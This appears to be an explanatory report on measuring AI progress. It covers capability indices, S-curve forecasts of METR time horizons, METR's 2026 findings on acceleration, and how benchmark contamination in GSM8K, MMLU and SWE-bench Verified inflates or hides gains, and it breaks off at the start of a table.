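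The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Epoch AI accepts that a single number for ability is an oversimplification. The index also has the faults of the tests it contains. If developers train their models specifically to do well on those tests, the index will rise more than the models' general ability.

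### Testing for a trend break

A combined index helps detect a stall only if it reacts quickly. In simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. The simulation changed the pace on a single date, and a gradual change would be harder to spot.

Detecting a slowdown could take longer than detecting a speedup. Halving the pace changes the trend line's slope half as much as doubling it does, because halving removes half a year's normal progress from each year and doubling adds a full year's. A complete stop would change the slope as much as a doubling, so it should show up about as quickly if developers kept releasing and testing models at the same rate.

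Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a trend break in four real series:

| Measure | What it covers | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR time horizon, on a log scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several tests, from school competitions to FrontierMath | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing working code in five attempts, without outside tools | No |

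Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves for each series. One was a straight line, another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line whose slope could change at one date. The other five kept getting steeper, at different rates.

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the candidates by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. The conclusions held for four ways of choosing the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

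On the three series that sped up, the separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual series, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also could not say exactly what caused the change, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning all within a few months.

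The three series also include many of the same models and mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Developers can use those checks to train their models, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML V2 is partial evidence for this, because its tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the conditions that developers have recently trained for. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for a trend break could easily have missed one.

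The comparison could show that progress had sped up, but it was a weak test of whether progress was about to level off, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling.

### An S-curve with its top in sight

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a curve that does have a ceiling. They used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

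h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

The horizon h depends on the release date d, and γ is the level at which the curve flattens out. The curve rises almost exponentially at first, then almost linearly, then more and more slowly as it approaches γ. Growth begins to slow at the inflection point, which Ge and colleagues estimated at 6 June 2025. If they were right, growth in the horizon, measured in minutes, was already slowing when they published in February 2026.

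Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counts over 2,000 times as much as missing a 3.5-minute horizon by 10%, so the errors on the few newest models decide the result. Ge and colleagues also scored both curves on the data used to fit them.

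In a second model, Ge and colleagues multiplied two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. The basic-ability curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would reach its own in June 2026. They argue that a series of new techniques can look like steady exponential growth, because gains from each new technique speed up as gains from the last level off. On this view, progress flattens only when no new technique arrives. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

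#### Why early data cannot fix the top

Far below its top, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. When x is well below zero, σ(x) is close to e^x, and the formula becomes approximately

h ≈ γ · e^(δ₂) · e^(δ₁d)

Early data can determine the growth rate δ₁ and the product γ · e^(δ₂), but not the ceiling γ by itself. A ceiling ten times higher fits almost equally well if the inflection comes later, by about 23 months for a horizon that doubles every seven months.

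The table compares an exponential with two S-curves. All three start at one minute and initially double every seven months.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve, top of 1,000 minutes | S-curve, top of 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 42 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 56 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 70 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 84 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After 42 months the three curves are within about 6% of one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is about as long as the curves give at that point, and METR's interval for it runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Even at 56 months, a single measurement that imprecise would not be enough to tell the curves apart.

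#### What later models scored

The first model of Ge and colleagues implies a maximum horizon that can be checked, because an S-curve is at half its final height at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. Doubling those figures gives a maximum of roughly 190 to 220 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had probably passed that level before the paper appeared. METR's January figures give it a time horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, but the confidence interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, is too wide to rule out the curve.

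The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, is stronger evidence against the curve. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for it. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the curve's top by the same 55% gives at most about 340 minutes, less than half of 12 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes, so the curve is consistent with this result only if the true horizon was at the very bottom of the interval.

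The same estimate is also higher than exponential growth would predict. A doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the new tasks would have given about seven hours. Lee explains that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact of METR's shortage of hard tasks. METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them.

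By May 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest its tasks could measure reliably. After that, a flat line would have shown only that METR needed harder tasks. This limit also prevented a test of Ge and colleagues' second model, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026.

### METR's reports of November 2026

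In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This counts against a general plateau in mid-2026, although only a few months had passed since the two forecasts were due to diverge.

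Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that a trend in programming is a poor measure of ability at other work. They are from a single date, so they cannot show how quickly judgment is improving.

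In a separate investigation from August to October 2026, METR staff looked for a trend break at Anthropic by reviewing internal data, including scores on the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express quotes the main result, that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of this acceleration comes from models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier Anthropic document put the figure at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the increase to 1.9 to the addition of new, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A forecaster who can see only released models may therefore notice a trend break late.

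The estimate also depends on the comparison period. METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like a larger acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account, METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it included models from all developers, and from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method.

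OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change across the industry. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimated a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the periods overlap and the versions of the index differ.

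METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that assessment.

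These results make a general stall in late 2026 unlikely on the kinds of tasks the indices cover. They are weaker evidence that the pace of progress had doubled, because the size of the change depends heavily on which models METR included.

### Why "slower" depends on the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to measuring the pace of progress at all. A claim that AI is speeding up or slowing down needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are.

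On its newer tasks, METR measured a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Period | Change in horizon | Gain per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | 60 to 214 minutes | 29 minutes | 89 days |
| August to November 2025 | 214 to 320 minutes | 30 minutes | 188 days |

Progress continued at the same pace when measured in minutes but slowed by half when measured in doublings. The estimates are too uncertain to establish either trend, but the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. Minutes are the better measure for someone who thinks each extra hour matters equally, and doubling time is better for someone who thinks each doubling does.

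Success rates raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate rose by slightly more percentage points on the shorter tasks, but it only doubled there, while it nearly tripled on the longer ones.

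The objection also applies to a combined index, because its units are evenly spaced only if the assumed S-shaped curve is right. One could stretch part of the ability scale and reshape the curve to match without changing any predicted score. A trend that was straight on the original scale could then slow down or accelerate on the stretched one, and the benchmark results could not show which scale was correct.

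The choice of tasks also matters. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's horizons greatly overstates what models can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and notes that Claude Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon, but it changes the measured pace only if reliability improves faster or slower than the 50% horizon does.

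Lewis's objection applies to statements about capability in general. A forecaster can still ask whether the ECI will gain 10 points next year, or which curve best predicts its next value. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is therefore a valid test of how its four measures behave, whatever they imply about capability.

A complete halt also shows up on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. If no model beats GPT-4 on an index for a year, no such rescaling of the index will show progress over that year. But whether a small gain counts as a slowdown depends on the units, so a forecaster has to choose both the units and the threshold before seeing the results.

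## GSM8K, MMLU and their rewritten copies

A combined index is only as accurate as the scores that go into it, and those scores can rise because of contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. Contamination can make a stall look like progress, or hide real progress. MMLU has been on the public web since 2020, and GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems, since OpenAI published it in 2021. To measure the effect of contamination, researchers have written new versions of both tests. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new version of GSM8K, but the strongest models scored almost the same.

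### How test material reaches training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list several ways test questions can enter this training data. A web crawler may copy both the benchmark's files and blog posts, lecture notes or worked solutions that discuss the questions. Question-and-answer collections used later in training may overlap with a benchmark. A developer may also add test questions to get a higher score.

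Some answers were online before the benchmark existed. MMLU's questions came from free sources such as practice papers, so removing every copy of MMLU from the training data would still leave the originals. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that draws heavily on Wikipedia. They recommend checking the age of a test's sources as well as its release date. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* points out that testers can also leak questions by running a private test on a commercial model, which sends the questions to its developer.

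The effect on the score depends on what the training data contains:

| In the training data | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The question with its answer | The model can repeat the answer without solving the problem |
| The question without its answer | A smaller gain, because the model still has to find the answer |
| A paraphrase or translation with the answer | The model may recognise the problem in other words, and simple text filters will probably miss it |
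| Other questions in the same format | The model gets better at this kind of question, including ones it has never seen |

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives MMLU examples for the first two rows. One question appears almost word for word, with its answer, in the training data of Meta's Llama models. Another appears on a page without the options or the answer.

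Paraphrased test questions are difficult to remove from training data. The developers of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, tried hard to filter out test questions, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) still found many questions in the data that matched test questions in meaning but not in wording.

### What a leak does to a score

Suppose that 100 of the 500 questions in Tidewater, the invented shipping-law test, leak into a model's training data, and the model answers all 100 correctly. It can solve 80% of the other 400 questions, which adds 320 correct answers. Its score is 420 out of 500, or 84%, although its accuracy on new questions is only 80%. In general, if a share c of the questions leaks and the model always answers those correctly, its score is

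s = c + (1 − c)p

where p is its accuracy on questions it has not seen. Here is how changes in p and c from one year to the next affect the score:

| | True accuracy, p | Share leaked, c | Score, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stall that looks like progress | 80% → 80% | 0% → 20% | 80% → 84% |
| Progress that looks like a stall | 80% → 84% | 20% → 0% | 84% → 84% |
| Progress that looks slower than it is | 80% → 85% | 20% → 20% | 84% → 88% |

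In the second row, the developer removes the leaked questions from the training data, which lowers the score by as much as the better model raises it. In the last row, the leak stays the same size, but the model cannot improve on questions it already answers from memory, so a true gain of five points raises the score by only four.

A single contaminated record can also cause a stall, because a frontier score never falls. If a model with a true accuracy of 80% sets a record of 84% because of a leak, later clean models with accuracies of 81%, 82% and 83% will be real improvements, but the frontier score will stay at 84%.

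Models do not always memorize leaked questions. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and a model with true accuracy p answers a share m of those correctly, the leak adds c(m − p) to its score. For the same m, models with higher true accuracy gain less. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and a model answers all the leaked ones correctly, the leak adds 12 points at a true accuracy of 40%, 4 points at 80% and 1 point at 95%.

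Leaked questions can help with the rest of the test, though the formula assumes they do not. In *Soft Contamination*, training on paraphrased questions also improved accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark. In one experiment, this training raised scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 points, while scores on a comparison test stayed flat. But when the researchers did the same with MBPP, a set of short programming problems, scores also rose on HumanEval, a separate programming test, so some of that gain was probably real skill.

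### GSM1k

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to find out how much of the GSM8K scores came from familiarity with the test. People wrote the problems without help from language models and the researchers kept them private, so the models tested could not have trained on them.

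The comparison works only if the two tests are equally difficult. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They also dropped some problems so that the size of the answers matched GSM8K's. These cuts left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

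People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. GSM1k therefore seems about as hard as GSM8K, and possibly slightly easier, though 14 people are too few to measure a small difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested models between April and July 2024. The model with the largest drop scored eight percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three points, so the largest drops are real. Microsoft's Phi models and nearly all of Mistral's did worse on GSM1k, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models to a lesser extent. Some little-known models near the top of Hugging Face's public ranking also scored substantially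 lower on GSM1k, which suggests that their developers had optimised them for GSM8K.

Even the models with clear drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the problems in GSM1k, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models scored little or no lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and some Claude models scored higher. Either their developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for its largest model alone.

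The formula supports this explanation, but it also shows that the comparison can miss leaks in strong models. A model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most five points from a leak, even if it has memorised all of GSM8K. Sampling error at that level hides gaps of less than about 1.7 points, so about a third of the test could have leaked without producing a clear drop. The strongest models' training data may therefore have contained many GSM8K problems. But their scores were close to their true ability, so most of the rise in the frontier score was real.

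Leaked questions are probably only part of the reason for the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the grades passed on information about the right reasoning. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also fit a model to a test by collecting training problems similar to those in the test, or by releasing whichever version scores best on it.

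Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. Publication lets other researchers check the problems, but later models can then train on them.

### MMLU-CF

Scores dropped much more on a new version of MMLU. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *MMLU-CF* that GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on their replacement. The gap can't all be attributed to leaked questions, because the researchers deliberately made the new test harder.

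MMLU-CF began with 2.7 million multiple-choice questions extracted from public web pages. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of those that passed basic checks from 0 to 9, and the researchers favoured questions rated around 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions had ratings below 4. To make memorised answers less useful, the researchers reworded the questions, shuffled the options and often replaced one option with "None of the other choices". When that option replaces the correct answer, a model has to rule out every other option, which is harder even if it has never seen the question. Models may also have seen many of the questions in their earlier wording, since the originals were on the public web.

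Most of the gap probably comes from extra difficulty. Across 20 of the models Zhao and colleagues tested, scores dropped by 11 to 19 points, averaging 15. Leaks would probably affect some models far more than others, as they seem to have done on GSM8K.

Differences between successive models are more informative than the average drop:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% |
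| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3% | 71.6% |

Llama 3.3 scored four points higher than Llama 3 on MMLU but did not improve on MMLU-CF. Qwen2.5 gained three points over Qwen2 on MMLU and nearly eight on MMLU-CF. The extra headroom on MMLU-CF explains part of that difference, but Qwen's gain there is also somewhat larger in log-odds (0.43, compared with 0.28 to 0.36 on MMLU, depending on the ceiling used).

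Leaks could explain both patterns, if Llama 3.3's training data contained more of MMLU than Llama 3's, and Qwen2.5's contained less than Qwen2's. Differences in protocol or in the skills developers trained for could also explain them. The two pairs show that MMLU can be misleading in either direction, but not how often this happens, because they are among the most striking in the results.

MMLU-CF can also be used to detect leaks without confusing them with differences in difficulty. It has 10,000 secret questions and 10,000 similar ones intended for publication. When the test was new, models scored within about a point on the two halves. If scores on the public half later rise above those on the secret half, extra difficulty cannot explain the gap. A gap of about 1.3 points would be statistically significant, so the comparison could detect a leak of about 4% of the public questions in a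 model with a true accuracy of 70%.

### Guessing the missing option

A model that has memorised a multiple-choice question may also be able to reproduce its wrong options. Deng and colleagues used this to test models whose training data is secret. They gave each model an MMLU question, its correct answer and two of the wrong options, then asked for the third wrong option. ChatGPT reproduced it word for word for 52% of the questions and GPT-4 for 57%. Two smaller open models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, did so for 1% or less.

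Deng and colleagues had first removed questions whose missing option would be easy to infer, such as those with yes-or-no answers or very similar options. As a check, they trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that the original models had already seen much of MMLU.

But it does not follow that leaks explain the improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4. The two models recalled similar shares of the options, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and a later version of ChatGPT's model scored 71.4%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each model had memorised the answers to exactly the share of questions on which it recalled the missing option. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

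p = (s − c) / (1 − c)

which is about 40% for ChatGPT and 68% for GPT-4. The gap in true accuracy would then be 28 points, almost twice the gap in scores.

Reddy M and Karmakar later repeated the test on six models from 2024 and 2025, using 513 MMLU questions. Five of the models reproduced the missing option exactly on 13% to 21% of questions, well below Deng and colleagues' figures, though the two studies filtered the questions differently. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, never did so, but it also scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions in another of their experiments, which suggests a fault in how they read its answers.

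Their headline claim is that 72.5% of questions trigger signs of memorisation. That figure is much weaker evidence because it includes cases where a model restored half the words of an option or a single missing word in the question. A good language model can often do that from context.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar test on three models. All three guessed the missing option much more often on existing benchmarks, including machine-learning questions from MMLU-Pro, than on newly generated questions. They still guessed a few options correctly on the new questions, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has seen the question.

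### Rewritten questions and newer models

Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. Accuracy fell by an average of seven points across the six models, and by about 15 points for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. The researchers attribute the drop to models having memorised the original wording. But indirect questions take an extra step to answer, so they may simply be harder. GPT-4o's score did not fall, perhaps because it had written the new versions.

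The newest results are for programming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 tasks from the coding test DeepSWE with scores on versions whose requirements or starting code were slightly changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. With so few tasks, each drop has a standard error of six or seven points if we treat the two versions as independent, so the true drops could be much smaller. The changes may also have made the tasks harder.

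*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports stronger evidence of leaks in base models, which have completed only pretraining. Some reproduced whole test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. This shows that the test was in the training data, but not how much its presence there raised the scores.

### Training on the test task

A model can also benefit from practice without seeing any of the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. Developers do it when, for example, they add questions and answers to the pretraining data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but found that it greatly distorts comparisons between models.

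They tested 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to describe these practices around then. Since larger training runs produce higher scores, they used a statistical model to compare old and new models at the same amount of pretraining computation. The newer models scored about seven points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

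Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models were only half a point ahead on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| | Gap before extra training | Gap after extra training |
|---|---|---|
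| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Evaluators usually score both by measuring how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. With this method, the newer models had almost no lead. They pulled ahead only when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

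Memorised answers would probably have helped under both protocols, so the newer models' advantage seems to be skill at multiple-choice questions. Their lead on MMLU also fell below one point when the questions came without answer options. That result is weaker evidence against leaks, because a model that had memorised the answer letters would lose its advantage too.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the lead artificially. They gave a copy of each older model the extra training and left the originals alone. The trained copies scored nine points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K.

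#### How much progress remained

To measure progress, they plotted the best score at each level of pretraining computation and compared the curve for models from before November 2023 with the curve for all models. After the extra training, the area between the curves shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. About a sixth of the apparent progress remained on MMLU and about a fifth on GSM8K.

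These fractions apply only to progress per unit of computation in open models. Models with more pretraining still scored higher after the adjustment, so developers could improve models by using more computing power. Newer models were also often cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B.

The adjustment may also remove some real progress. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of maths problems can learn maths as well as the format, and GSM8K is supposed to measure grade-school maths. The result is easier to interpret on MMLU, which is meant to measure knowledge and for which the extra questions came from other tests.

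Differences in the amount of task practice can make a curve look flat even while models improve. The Pythia models, an older family, all scored close to chance on MMLU regardless of size. After the extra training, their scores rose with size much as those of newer families did. Among older models in general, 64,000 practice examples cut the computation needed to score above chance to roughly a twentieth.

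Practice could also cause a slowdown later. It raises scores a lot when developers first adopt it, but more practice adds less once every model has had plenty. The frontier score would then rise more slowly even if models kept gaining knowledge at the same rate.

### How much models forget

Leaked test questions may have little effect if the model sees them early in a long training run. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues planted questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, in their own models' training data. They then compared each model's accuracy on the planted questions with its accuracy on questions they had held back.

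They trained their largest model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla study recommended. It correctly answered 52% of the held-back questions, 68% of those they had planted as exact copies four times, and 95% of those they had planted 144 times. If a fifth of a test leaked four times, the score would rise by 0.2 × (0.68 − 0.52), or about three points, compared with nearly ten if the model recalled every leaked question perfectly.

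More training on clean text reduced the effect further. A model with 124 million parameters gained no measurable advantage even from questions planted 144 times, after further clean training equal to five times the recommended amount. Bordt and colleagues also planted questions four times partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a larger open model. This raised its accuracy on them by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training.

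Many developers train their models for much longer than the Chinchilla study recommended. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times the recommended amount of text, so test questions that leaked into the early training text may no longer affect its scores.

It is less clear that frontier models forget popular tests. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text, four copies of a question added five points to the smallest model's score and 20 points to the largest model's. Models also remembered questions best when copies appeared throughout training, which is likely for tests that many websites repeat. If a test leaks into the last stages of training, the model has little time to forget it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 evidently had not forgotten much of MMLU, since they could fill in missing answer options.

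### Detecting a leak

No single method can find every leak and measure its effect on the score:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Paraphrases, translations and the effect on the score |
| Likelihood tests | The probabilities the model assigns to words | The difference between a memorised question and a typical one |
| Order tests | Those probabilities and a test file with a fixed order | Leaks of single questions or shuffled files |
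| Missing-option test | Access to the model | Leaks that leave out the wrong options |
| New questions | Careful writers and a check on difficulty | The difference between leaks and practice |

The usual way to check for text overlap is to look for identical runs of words. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 tokens when it developed GPT-3. For PaLM, Google counted a question as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-token runs appeared in the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, including GSM8K problems. Outsiders cannot run such checks when a developer keeps its training data secret.

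Looser matching finds more leaks but makes it less clear what counts as a leak. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which introduces a search tool that accepts similar words, lists 36 suspected leaks that only the looser search flagged. One is a statement that charges in a direct-current circuit flow in one direction. A physics textbook might contain the same sentence, and learning it would be ordinary study.

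Likelihood tests rely on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text they saw in training. Among the models Zhang and colleagues compared, the chat version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B assigned GSM8K the highest probability and the base version assigned it the lowest, yet both had similar drops on GSM1k. Some likelihood tests do little better than random guessing at identifying individual texts from real pretraining data. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) adds that researchers validated many detection methods on older benchmarks, not on the tests commonly used to judge leading models.

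Order tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a random shuffle. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not favor it, so a clear preference suggests a leak. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) applied this method to MMLU and used GPT-2 as a control. GPT-2 came out before MMLU, so if it favors a file's published order, the cause must be a pattern in the file itself. The researchers therefore excluded the files whose order GPT-2 favored when they examined newer models.

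### Fresh questions

Writing questions after a model has finished training rules out direct leaks. LiveBench adds problems every month, drawn from recent programming, mathematics and reasoning challenges, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). LiveCodeBench does the same for programming, using problems from competition websites. Zhao and colleagues note that frequent updates make testing expensive, because testers have to rerun models on each new set.

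Another option is to keep the questions secret, although the limited evidence does not show that private tests saturate more slowly than public ones. Rewording programming questions may not be enough if a model has memorised the published fix, as happened with SWE-bench.

Regular updates also make stalls harder to identify. Suppose the record on a test is 70%, and a new edition appears with harder questions. The old record-holder scores 66% on it and a new model scores 70%. The record looks flat, but the new model is four points better on the same questions. Testers can see this only if they rerun older models on each edition.

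Developers can train on earlier editions and similar problems, so new questions do not remove the effect of practice. *Soft Contamination* therefore recommends publishing each score alongside a score on a control test from the same field. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related check that compares benchmarks to look for inflated scores after a test's release. If a model gains ten points on GSM8K and none on a similar test where it had enough room to improve, the gain is probably specific to GSM8K.

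## SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix faults in real software. The best score reached 80.9% in November 2025 and then did not rise for more than four months. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the problems that models failed had faulty tests, and its figures seemed to imply that the highest achievable score was about 84%. In April, a new model scored 93.9%. Scores had therefore stalled below the ceiling, although memorised fixes may explain part of the rise.

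### How the test works

Each problem comes from a fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a description of the fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests fail on the old code and pass if the repair works, while others check that the change has not broken anything else. The model never sees the tests and its change has to pass all of them, so the floor is close to zero.

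Many tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

Most of the repairs are small. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52% (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of the ability to design new software or work in unfamiliar code.

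### The slow months

Brand and Denain give the earliest scores below, and OpenAI gives the August 2025 score. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, attributes the 80.9% score to Claude Opus 4.5. The next three scores come from the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, and the last two come from Digital Applied (2026), which cites a later Anthropic report.

| Date | Model | Score |
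|---|---|---|
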